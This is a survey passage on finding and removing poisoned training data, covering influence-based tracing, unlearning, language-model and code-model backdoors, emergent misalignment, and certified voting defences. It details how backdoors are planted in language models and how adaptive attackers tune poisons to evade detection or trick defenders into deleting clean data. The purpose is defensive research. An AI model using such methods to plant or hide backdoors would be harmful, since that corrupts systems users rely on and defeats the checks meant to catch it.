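Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each, at least 98.4% of the examples left at the end were poisons, and the procedure found at least 96.8% of all the poisons. Tracing took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor for each of bullseye polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10. Clean-label poisons lie closer to clean data than backdoor poisons do, so the procedure needed an average of 10.7 rounds for bullseye polytope, compared with 3.2 for the backdoor.

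Unlike the removal loop, Poison Forensics does not stop when the target's label changes, which makes it better suited to cleaning a dataset for later use. The few poisons it misses also seem to be weak. In one attack, a pair of glasses caused a face-recognition model to name the wrong person. When Shan and colleagues removed only the poisons their method had missed and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen poisons.

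The poisons also do not have to be rare. The image backdoors in these tests made up 10% of the training data, a share large enough that FIT's search for outliers could miss them. But the poisons must form their own cluster, and they did not in later tests on computer code.

### Comparing influence before and after a change

Delta-Influence goes back to scoring examples one at a time. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Δ-Influence*, and a journal published the work in 2026 as *Delta-Influence*. The defender first calculates each training example's influence on the target, using influence functions. They then make several altered copies of the target. Each copy gets a random new label and a random change to the picture, such as blurring, rotation or different colours. For every copy j and training example i, the defender calculates

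change(i, j) = influence of i on copy j − influence of i on the original target

where a positive influence supports the label in question. A poison supports one particular combination of input and label, and every copy breaks that combination, so the poison's influence should drop each time. A clean example's influence may drop for some copies and rise for others. The defender flags an example if its influence drops by more than a chosen amount for nearly all the copies, usually allowing one exception.

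Suppose there are eight copies and the required drop is 5. A poison and a clean dog photograph both have an influence of 20 on the attacked bird, so the original scores alone cannot separate them. The poison's influence is at most 4 on any copy, a drop of at least 16 each time, so the defender flags it. The dog photograph's influence stays above 15 for three of the copies, a drop of less than 5, so the photograph remains in the training set.

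Li and colleagues compared this with two recent estimators. EK-FAC makes influence functions practical for large networks by approximating the Hessian, and TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections. In two of the attacks, the poisons carry wrong labels and a trigger, either a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. They trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, or on CIFAR-100 with 125 poisons (350 for the patch attack). Each cell gives the share of the poisons that the method flagged, followed by the share of flagged images that were poisons.

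| Dataset and attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 70.6% / 1.4% | 100% / 2.9% | 100% / 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 49.8% / 1.0% | 17.4% / 0.8% | 19.4% / 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 93.6% / 1.9% | 67.1% / 2.8% | 99.1% / 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% / 0.5% | 96.8% / 0.9% | 100% / 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 48.0% / 0.2% | 47.2% / 0.4% | 62.4% / 2.1% |
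| CIFAR-100, patch | 100% / 1.4% | 70.0% / 3.2% | 96.9% / 37.3% |

Li and colleagues removed the flagged images, retrained, and counted a defence as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six settings and EK-FAC in three.

Most of the images that Delta-Influence flags are still clean. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, its precision of 13.3% implies that it flagged about 3,800 images, about 3,300 of them clean. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd's loop removed far fewer clean images in their own tests, but nobody has compared it with Delta-Influence on the same attacks. The thresholds were also tuned on a small validation set, which a defender facing an unknown attack may not have.

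Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately. Changing only the label found nearly all the trigger poisons but flagged many more clean images. Changing only the picture usually flagged fewer clean images but missed too many poisons. On CIFAR-10, it found only 26.4% of the poisons that used the faint pattern.

On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only about 97 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, but removing the images it flagged stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 poisons and left those 97 in the data, the attack still succeeded every time. This fits the earlier estimate by Yang and colleagues that about 40 of 500 such poisons are responsible for the attack's success. The two removals are not perfectly comparable, because the first also discarded about 2,800 clean images and the second discarded none. Each success rate probably comes from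 only three trials, but CIFAR-100 gave the same result.

The search also depends on starting from the model's wrong prediction. When Li and colleagues started from a known poison in the training set instead, they found only 8.4% of the gradient-matching poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. Poisons contribute to the target's label but need not influence one another much.

If the defender has several affected inputs, combining them reduces false alarms. For a patch backdoor on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the share of flagged images that were poisons rose from 49% with one input to 67% with five. Using ten inputs instead of five added almost nothing.

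### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Poison Forensics uses a rough version in step 3 to test which cluster is responsible, and it can discard the altered copy afterwards. A defender who repairs a model by unlearning has to deploy the altered version, so errors matter more.

Li and colleagues tried four ways to remove the effect of the images that Delta-Influence had flagged without retraining the model from scratch. The simplest is to continue training the existing model on the remaining data. This removed the attacks about as well as retraining did, with less computation, and left the model more accurate on Imagenette.

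Two other methods act on the flagged images directly. SCRUB moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those images, and SSD shrinks the parameters that matter most for them. Both removed the attacks but lowered the model's accuracy, because most of the flagged images were clean and the model lost useful information along with the poisons. With EK-FAC's longer lists, SCRUB left a model that was no better than an untrained one. The fourth method trains the model to imitate a deliberately bad one on the flagged images, but it did not reliably remove the poisons.

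These results are more favourable to unlearning than earlier ones. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which unlearning algorithms failed against gradient matching even when given a complete list of the poisons. Continued training is therefore a reasonable first attempt when retraining takes too much compute, but the defender should check the model's prediction on the target afterwards and keep the option of retraining.

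### What changes when the output is text

An image classifier picks one label from a short list, but a language model writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each chosen from tens of thousands of possibilities. The defender therefore has no single adversarial label from which to calculate the target's gradient, and has to decide which part of the answer was wrong.

The stopping rule is also less clear for language models. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may give a harmful answer to a prompt once and a harmless one the next time. The defender therefore can't stop removing training examples as soon as the output changes, as they could with a classifier's label. They have to measure how often the harmful behaviour occurs over many prompts and decide what rate is acceptable.

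Repeated retraining is possible for a small classifier but unrealistic for a large language model trained on billions of documents. Most experiments therefore study fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. Their results may not carry over to pretraining, the much larger first stage of training.

### Tracing through internal representations

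Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, replace parameter gradients with something much smaller. Their method, RepT, works with the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for each token. It makes a signature for each training example by joining two such lists:

- the layer's numbers for the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model was asked
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's numbers at the first token of the response, which describes how they would have to change to produce that response

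The defender computes the same kind of signature for the bad output and ranks the training examples by their signatures' cosine similarity to it. RepT usually picks the layer whose numbers differ most from those of the layer before it.

In the main tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 250 (5%) were poisoned. In one dataset, the poisons were harmful requests with compliant answers. In the other, they planted a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the response when a prompt began with the letters "TY". The table shows the share of poisons among the 250 highest-ranked examples, as a range over the three models. Random ranking would give 5%.

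| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| RepT | 96.6–99.2% | 99.7–99.9% |
| LESS | 24.0–29.2% | 4.9–7.7% |
| TracIn | 13.2–21.0% | 5.0–6.5% |
| Influence functions | 10.0–23.1% | 4.2–5.8% |

The gradient methods did poorly partly because each example's gradient is an average over its tokens, which tends to make the gradients of short responses larger. Methods that use dot products therefore favour short responses, much as TracInCP favours images with high loss. LESS, like GAS, uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients, and it was the best gradient method on harmful answers. But scaling the gradients doesn't fully solve the problem, because LESS did no better than chance on the backdoor for one of the models.

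The gradient methods did better on factual errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples, 100 of which gave the chemical symbol for silver as "Na" instead of "Ag". On one model, 97.5% of the ten examples ranked highest by influence functions contained the error, but this fell to 43% for the top 100, compared with 97% for RepT. RepT can also score single tokens, and it identified "Na" in the training text as the source of the error.

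RepT is also fast when fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. In that setting it took 0.43 hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, while LESS took 140 hours.

The near-perfect scores may be partly due to easy tests. The poisons in each set closely resemble one another and differ from the clean examples in subject or in starting with "TY". Half of the signature describes the prompt, so RepT could find many poisons just by matching prompts. A harder test would include clean examples that contain the trigger but have normal answers.

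### Choosing which behaviour to trace

Three of the same researchers later ran a test of this kind in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on school science questions, each with an answer and an explanation. They gave some training examples a wrong answer and others an explanation that belonged to a different question. Then they traced the model's behaviour using four separate measures: the average loss over the whole response, the average loss over the explanation, the model's score for the answer token, and the margin between that score and the score of the best competing answer.

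The part of the output used for scoring determined which corrupted examples ranked highest. Scores based on the answer token or the margin found wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, while scores based on the explanation loss reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where a simple gradient comparison reached 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer margin.

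When the loss is averaged over the whole response, a wrong answer can have little effect on it because the answer is such a small part of the text. If the answer is one token in a 60-token response, it gets one sixtieth of the weight. GAS would not solve this, because the other 59 tokens still largely determine the gradient's direction.

The researchers then planted a backdoor that produced a wrong answer only when the trigger appeared in a certain context. They also added examples that had the same trigger in other contexts, with correct answers. The attack succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it. The harmless examples misled a ranking based purely on similar representations, which flagged 21% of them as suspects, compared with 10% for random selection. This method was simpler than RepT, but the result confirms that a method can match triggers without finding the examples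 that caused the wrong answer.

TracIn worked well when it traced the answer token, with an AUPRC of 0.872. The AUPRC was 0.481 for the whole response and 0.104, no better than chance, for the explanation. Removing the top 10% of examples and retraining cut the attack's success rate to about 5% with little change in accuracy. The other three gradient methods, including LESS and TRAK, reached an AUPRC of at most 0.22 whichever behaviour they traced. A defender therefore has to choose the method and the behaviour together, and retraining is the best way to check both choices.

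### A few poisoned files among millions

Companies that train large models rarely keep the checkpoints and gradients that GAS requires. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) traces insecure code suggestions without them. The poisoned files make a code-completion model write insecure code when a trigger appears. For example, the code may skip the security check on a web connection. The fine-tuning set has 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, or 0.025%.

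The CodeTracer method starts from one insecure code suggestion. A separate language model is used to describe the security flaw and list ways an attacker could disguise it. CodeTracer then splits every training file into functions, because a few bad lines would make little difference to the representation of a long file. It compares each function with the insecure code and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. Finally, the language model is used to check whether each of these files contains the same flaw.

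Gao and colleagues tested eight attacks across three kinds of security flaw. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and once those files were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Each trace took less than a minute and cost about 33 cents. Poison Forensics missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files in the same tests, because the poisoned code looked too much like ordinary code to form a separate cluster.

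CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test. This is less than 0.1% of the clean data, but with only 20 poisons, more than half of the flagged files were clean. Some of them may contain the same security flaw, since programmers make such mistakes without any attacker. CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the bad output and does not measure their influence on the model, so it cannot distinguish a poison from a clean file with the same mistake. Removing both may be acceptable to a company that wants to stop the insecure suggestions, but a flag is weak evidence against whoever supplied the file.

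The method also worked with the same number of poisons among 8 million clean files. Such small shares are realistic. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the models write gibberish. The attack did not need more documents for the largest model, even though it had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest.

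This is a problem for filters that discard a fixed share of the data. Discarding 1% of 100 million documents removes a million, nearly all clean, to catch at most 250 poisons. Searching for outliers in influence may work better, because each poison has to outweigh more clean data as the dataset grows and so should stand out more. But the number of clean documents that score high by chance also grows. If their anomaly scores followed a standard normal distribution, about 135,000 of 100 million would exceed the cutoff of 3 that Hammoudeh and Lowd used for image poisoning. The defender would need a much higher cutoff or a second check, like CodeTracer's last step, on the top-ranked documents.

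### Behaviour with no small set of causes

Tracing is harder when a model is trained with rewards. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many responses, called rollouts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some early rollouts. The behaviour had a definite cause to find, because in a closely related earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random ones made no difference.

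When Nautiyal used GAS to select as many rollouts as had received the extra reward, 38 to 42% of those selected had received it, compared with about 9% by chance. Ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Both scores mainly detected which training steps had changed the model at all. Among those steps, neither was better than chance, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient. Scoring each rollout separately gave results that varied between training runs and even between two sets of responses from the same model.

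Many unwanted behaviours have no planted cause. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and others, who found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was spread so widely over the training data that filtering it out would remove much of the data. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) cites a similar result by Lee and others, who ranked fine-tuning documents by their influence on seven behaviours of the language model OLMo 3. For six of the seven, removing the top-ranked documents did no better than removing random ones. Lee and others suggest that fine-tuning had brought out behaviours the model had already learned in pretraining, in which case no fine-tuning document would be their main source.

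Epifano studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The training set had 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary conversations. Of the fine-tuned model's coherent answers to general questions, 28.5% were misaligned.

An attempt to locate the harmful examples automatically failed a test on new data. Epifano therefore used the dataset's own labels, chose some of the harmful examples at random, and either deleted them or replaced the bad advice with correct answers to the same questions. These are the rates of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs:

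| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

In the bird experiments, removing part of the poison was often enough, but here deleting half of the bad advice hardly helped. The remaining bad advice still made up a third of the training set, and all of it taught the same behavior. The experiment doesn't test deleting all of the bad examples, which a defender who could find them would obviously do.

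Correction both removes bad advice and adds good advice. To separate these effects, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it gave no clear benefit, so the content of the new answers probably matters more than the text being new.

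Correct examples can also repair a model after poisoning. Epifano briefly trained a misaligned model on corrected medical answers, which lowered the misalignment rate by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on general conversations. Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the questions in the poisoned data, so for this kind of harm, a defender may need to know only the subject of the bad data, not which examples caused the problem. A backdoor might survive such a repair, because correct answers to prompts without the trigger do not teach the model to ignore it.

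## Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has read about influence-based removal will look for cases where it should fail, and Hammoudeh and Lowd name three. The poisons may be too few to stand out as a group, too numerous to count as outliers, or no more influential on the target than clean examples are.

Using very few poisons mainly hampers a defender who has to search for the target, because the search ranks each input by its κ-th strongest influence. Once the target is known, even a small attack is easy to trace. With only 10 poisons among about 67,000 film-review sentences, GAS ranked the poisons almost perfectly (AUPRC 0.999). Fewer than 10 did not reliably change the target's label, so an attacker using fewer would need an unusually easy target. The opposite approach, using very many poisons, requires control of something like 10% of the training data. GAS still found image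 backdoors better with about 5% of the data poisoned (0.984) than with 1% (0.848).

That leaves poisons whose influence looks ordinary. The paper *TraceGuard* describes a general pattern in which attackers learn to suppress whatever feature a defence treats as a sign of poisoning, while keeping the harmful effect. Koh and colleagues had found the same with common anomaly filters, which stopped attacks designed without them in mind but let through poisons designed to evade them. Those poisons raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Influence should be harder to suppress, because poisons without it cannot change the target's label. But GAS only estimates influence, and an attacker may be able to lower the estimate without losing much of the effect.

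### Poisons optimised to look uninfluential

Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this with the convex polytope attack, which their defence had handled worst. They gave the search for the poisons a second goal, which was to keep the poisons' estimated influence on the target low. These are the average AUPRC values with and without that goal:

| Task | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the poisons with GAS | 0.73 | 0.68 |
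| Finding the target with GAS | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Finding the target with GAS-L | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The first drop is small enough to be partly chance. The poisons became harder to find when the target was a bird (0.77 to 0.65) or a dog (0.66 to 0.56), slightly easier when it was a frog, and stayed about as easy to find when it was a deer. For the target search with GAS, an average of 0.78 means the target came first in between 56% and 78% of trials.

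The adapted attack succeeded in about 63% of trials, compared with 77.9% in the main tests. The extra calculation needed so much memory that Hammoudeh and Lowd had to reduce the attack to 40 poisons and estimate influence from only four checkpoints. They report that this smaller set-up alone cut the success rate to 64.3%. Lowering the influence scores may therefore have reduced the success rate by only about one percentage point, although Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the drop to it.

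The smaller set-up also weakened the defence more than the attacker's attempts to hide the poisons did. GAS found the poisons with an AUPRC of about 0.90 in the main tests, but only 0.73 in the smaller set-up before the attacker tried to hide anything. The reason is unclear, but poisons made with fewer checkpoints may work less evenly, so that some contribute little to the attack and rank low.

The removal loop deleted only about a dozen clean photographs on average, but it removed just 40% of the adapted poisons, compared with 65% in the main tests. For frogs, it removed about 7 of the 40 poisons. The attack on frogs worked in only 38% of trials, so some of those loops may have ended because the attack failed on retraining.

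The simulated attacker was weak because the memory of the researchers' graphics processor limited how many poisons it could use and how much of the training run it could follow. A real attacker could have far more memory, so we can't tell from this test how well GAS would work against a stronger attacker. The test also covers only one attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not adapt the text attack, where the attacker can only swap whole words and so has less freedom.

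The other adaptive test concerned image backdoors, which use a fixed trigger, so the attacker has nothing to optimise. The attacker instead chose inconspicuous pictures to carry the trigger, taking the 150 out of 2,000 that seemed least influential on a copy of the victim's model. The copy started from the same random parameters as the victim's model, which a real attacker would not know. GAS and GAS-L found the poisons with an AUPRC of 0.997 and 0.999 when the pictures were chosen at random, and between 0.925 and 0.947 when they were inconspicuous. The choice of picture apparently matters little when the trigger is the main cause of the wrong prediction.

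*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) found a larger effect in tests on models that summarise text. One of its two defences filters the training data by influence. When the attacker spread the poisons evenly over high and low influence levels, the filter caught 73.8% of them, down from 90.4%. The second defence, which tests the finished model by perturbing its inputs, still flagged every poisoned model, although the average score of 8.1 was close to the alarm threshold of 7.5. The poisons made up 10% of the data, a much larger share than in most of the attacks Hammoudeh and Lowd tested.

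### Tricking the defender into deleting clean data

The removal loop stops when the target's label changes, which makes sense only if the label was wrong. Suppose the model correctly labels a photograph of a dog, but the defender mistakes it for a target. The loop will then delete training examples until the model mislabels the photograph. Removing the poisons will not be enough to change the label, because thousands of ordinary dog photographs also support it.

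Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that an attacker could cause this mistake on purpose. Such an attacker has no particular target and wants only to make the model worse. In one of their backdoors, the poisons train the model to label cars carrying a trigger as dogs. If the attacker puts the trigger on a photograph of a dog instead, the model's answer is correct, and the poisons make it more confident. The poisons' influence can then be unusual enough for the search to identify the dog as a target. This happened in 5 to 20% of cases, depending on the trigger, and an attacker could keep trying with other photographs.

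The table shows what happened when the defender acted on the mistake. The original accuracy was about 99%.

| Trigger on the dog | Score | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | GAS | 45.8% | −14.8 |
| One pixel | GAS-L | 44.9% | −15.4 |
| Four pixels | GAS | 51.3% | −20.9 |
| Four pixels | GAS-L | 37.0% | −9.5 |
| Faint noise | GAS | 34.4% | −11.8 |
| Faint noise | GAS-L | 28.3% | −6.2 |

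When the trigger was on a car, so that the label really was wrong, the same procedure removed practically no clean data.

These figures come from the faster version of the loop, which doubles the number of examples removed with each retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd think the figures may understate the damage, since this version removed slightly less clean data than the standard loop in ordinary attacks. But doubling can also remove too many examples. If removing 2,600 would have been enough, a search that jumps from 2,500 to 5,000 removes almost twice as many as needed.

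The simplest remedy is for a person to check the target's true label before the loop starts. Anyone who looks at the photograph will see a dog, so the check stops the attack. It doesn't help when the model has made an ordinary mistake on a difficult photograph. The model's label is then wrong, so the loop starts and may delete a lot of clean data to correct an error that no attacker caused.

Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also suggest capping the number of examples removed or the loss of accuracy, and having a person investigate if the cap is exceeded. The defender could base the cap on the largest share of the data that an attacker might plausibly control. In the main image backdoor tests, the loop removed about 180 of 10,000 examples on average, including the poisons. A cap of 500 would have allowed that and still stopped the loop long before it deleted the 2,800 or more clean photographs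 lost here.

A third option is to stop before the prediction changes and remove only the examples whose scores are unusual enough. How well this works depends on the ranking. On dogs with the noise trigger, GAS ranked the poisons with an AUPRC of 0.987, so an early stop would remove mostly poisons. With the one-pixel trigger, its AUPRC was only 0.66. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose these remedies without reporting a test of them, but the first two take little compute, so there is little reason to leave them out.

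Other systems that delete data on request have a similar weakness. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) describes attackers who pose as data owners and ask a company to make its model forget certain examples. If the company doesn't check whether those examples were in the training set, the attackers can design them so that forgetting them damages the model.

### Manipulating the scores

Attribution scores estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a model, and researchers increasingly want to use them to decide who gets paid for data. This gives people a financial reason to manipulate the scores, and two papers from 2026 show how much manipulation is possible.

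Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied training in which ten participants improve a shared model, each using its own data, while a server scores their contributions. One participant manipulated what it sent to the server. On CIFAR-10, this raised its share of the credit from 5.5% to 16.8%, moving it from last place to second. The shared model's accuracy barely changed, at 76.8% before and 77.6% after, although in one other setting it fell by more than four points. A standard filter for unusual contributions caught the manipulator in at most 2% of rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

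This setting is quite different from data sanitization. The server scored whole participants by how much they improved the model, and the manipulator wanted a high score, whereas a poisoner trying to avoid detection wants a low one. But in both settings, a defender would learn little from checking the model's accuracy.

The other result is closer to the low-loss penalty. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books and imagined that the writers of 15 were paid according to attribution scores, while the other five books were free. The developer then trained the model further on the 15 paid books and made it partly unlearn the five free ones. The writers' share of the payments fell by 62.5% under the scoring method TRAK and by 16.7% under another method, LoGra. A language model acting as judge still recognised the style of the source book more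 often than before. However, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen passages from the paid books fell from 68% to 48%.

Keating and colleagues attribute the shift to gradient size. Further training shrinks the gradients of the authors' text, unlearning enlarges those of the free text, and the scores move towards the data that the model has learned less well. GAS ignores gradient size, so it might resist this better, but they did not test it. An outside poisoner does not control a model's later training. A defender has reason to keep the original checkpoints, since scores from a model that has had further training may point to the wrong examples.

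Defenders could respond by calculating how far a score could move. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives provable bounds on how much influence estimates can change when the training data changes slightly. Defenders could then give less weight to rankings that a small change might overturn.

### Guarantees from voting

Certified defences limit what any small set of poisons can do, however cleverly the attacker designs or hides them. The defender does not have to find the poisons or know the target.

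Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by dividing the training data among many classifiers. A fixed formula assigns each example to one of k groups, using only the content of that example. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on every new input. Adding or removing one training example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. For each prediction, the defender can then calculate

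guaranteed number of changes = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

where a runner-up that would win a tie gets one extra vote.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on the bird photograph, and 30 choose "bird", 14 "dog" and 6 other labels. The guarantee covers (30 − 14) ÷ 2 = 8 changes. In the worst case, each change moves one vote from "bird" to "dog", so eight changes produce a tie at 22 votes each. Levine and Feizi settle ties by the order of the labels, and "bird" comes before "dog" in CIFAR-10, so the answer is still "bird". A ninth change could make it 23 to 21 for "dog". An altered training photograph counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one group and the new version may land in another. The guarantee therefore covers four altered photographs.

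The guarantee also holds when the training data is already poisoned. If the attacker made no more than eight changes, the vote would have been "bird" without them too. But it guarantees only that the prediction is stable, as Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. If the classifiers would have chosen "dog" on clean data, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer.

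The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. In Levine and Feizi's results, the last column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images can withstand while keeping the correct label:

| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
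| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting works well for handwritten digits, which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the extra classifiers make the vote less accurate and the guarantee smaller. An undefended network reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but voting is not responsible for the whole gap, because Levine and Feizi used an older type of network.

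None of the CIFAR-10 settings comes close to guaranteeing protection against the attack on the bird. The attack's 50 altered photographs count as 100 changes, so the guarantee would require a lead of 200 votes. Even if every classifier agreed, the defender would need 200 of them, each trained on about 125 photographs. The attack might well fail against far fewer classifiers, but the defender would have no guarantee that it would.

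The guarantees are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because all the classifiers can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled pictures. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. These guarantees give no protection against clean-label attacks, which alter the pictures. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains larger guarantees for changed labels by examining the individual classifiers instead of assuming that one wrong label always flips a vote. For general poisoning, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers.

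Running many classifiers also takes a lot of computation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that the defender may have to train and store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction. It also states that voting defences cannot deal with backdoors, whereas *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) includes backdoors in the guarantee, provided that the trigger would not fool a model that had not been poisoned. The two positions are probably compatible. The defender can count the votes on an input with a trigger once it arrives, but can't check in advance how the vote would go for every trigger an attacker might choose.

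Hanneke and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every learning method when an attacker knows the test input and can replace a fixed share η of the training examples. Even if a perfect classifier exists, the lowest error that a method can guarantee grows in proportion to d × η, where d measures the complexity of the set of classifiers it chooses from. More training data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. The result is for the worst possible data, and for large neural networks d is so big that the formula gives little information about any particular model.
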